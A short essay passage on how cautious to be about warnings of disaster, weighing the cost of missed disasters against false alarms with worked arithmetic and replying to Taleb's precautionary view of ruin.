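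How cautious to be depends on how much worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm, and on how common real dangers are. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 warnings are real. Superforecasters who catch half of the real ones will raise about 158 false alarms, and those who catch 99% will raise about 891. Catching the additional five disasters therefore means about 733 more false alarms, or 150 for each disaster, which is worthwhile if a missed disaster is at least 150 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one warning in 10,000 is real, a missed disaster has to be about 15,000 times as bad to justify the extra false alarms.

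Taleb could reply that permanent ruin is easily that bad, and he may be right about a takeover. But a false alarm can also lead to deaths if people give up a technology that would have cured diseases. Someone who treats ruin as infinitely bad would have to ban anything with the slightest chance of causing it, which Taleb doesn't recommend.
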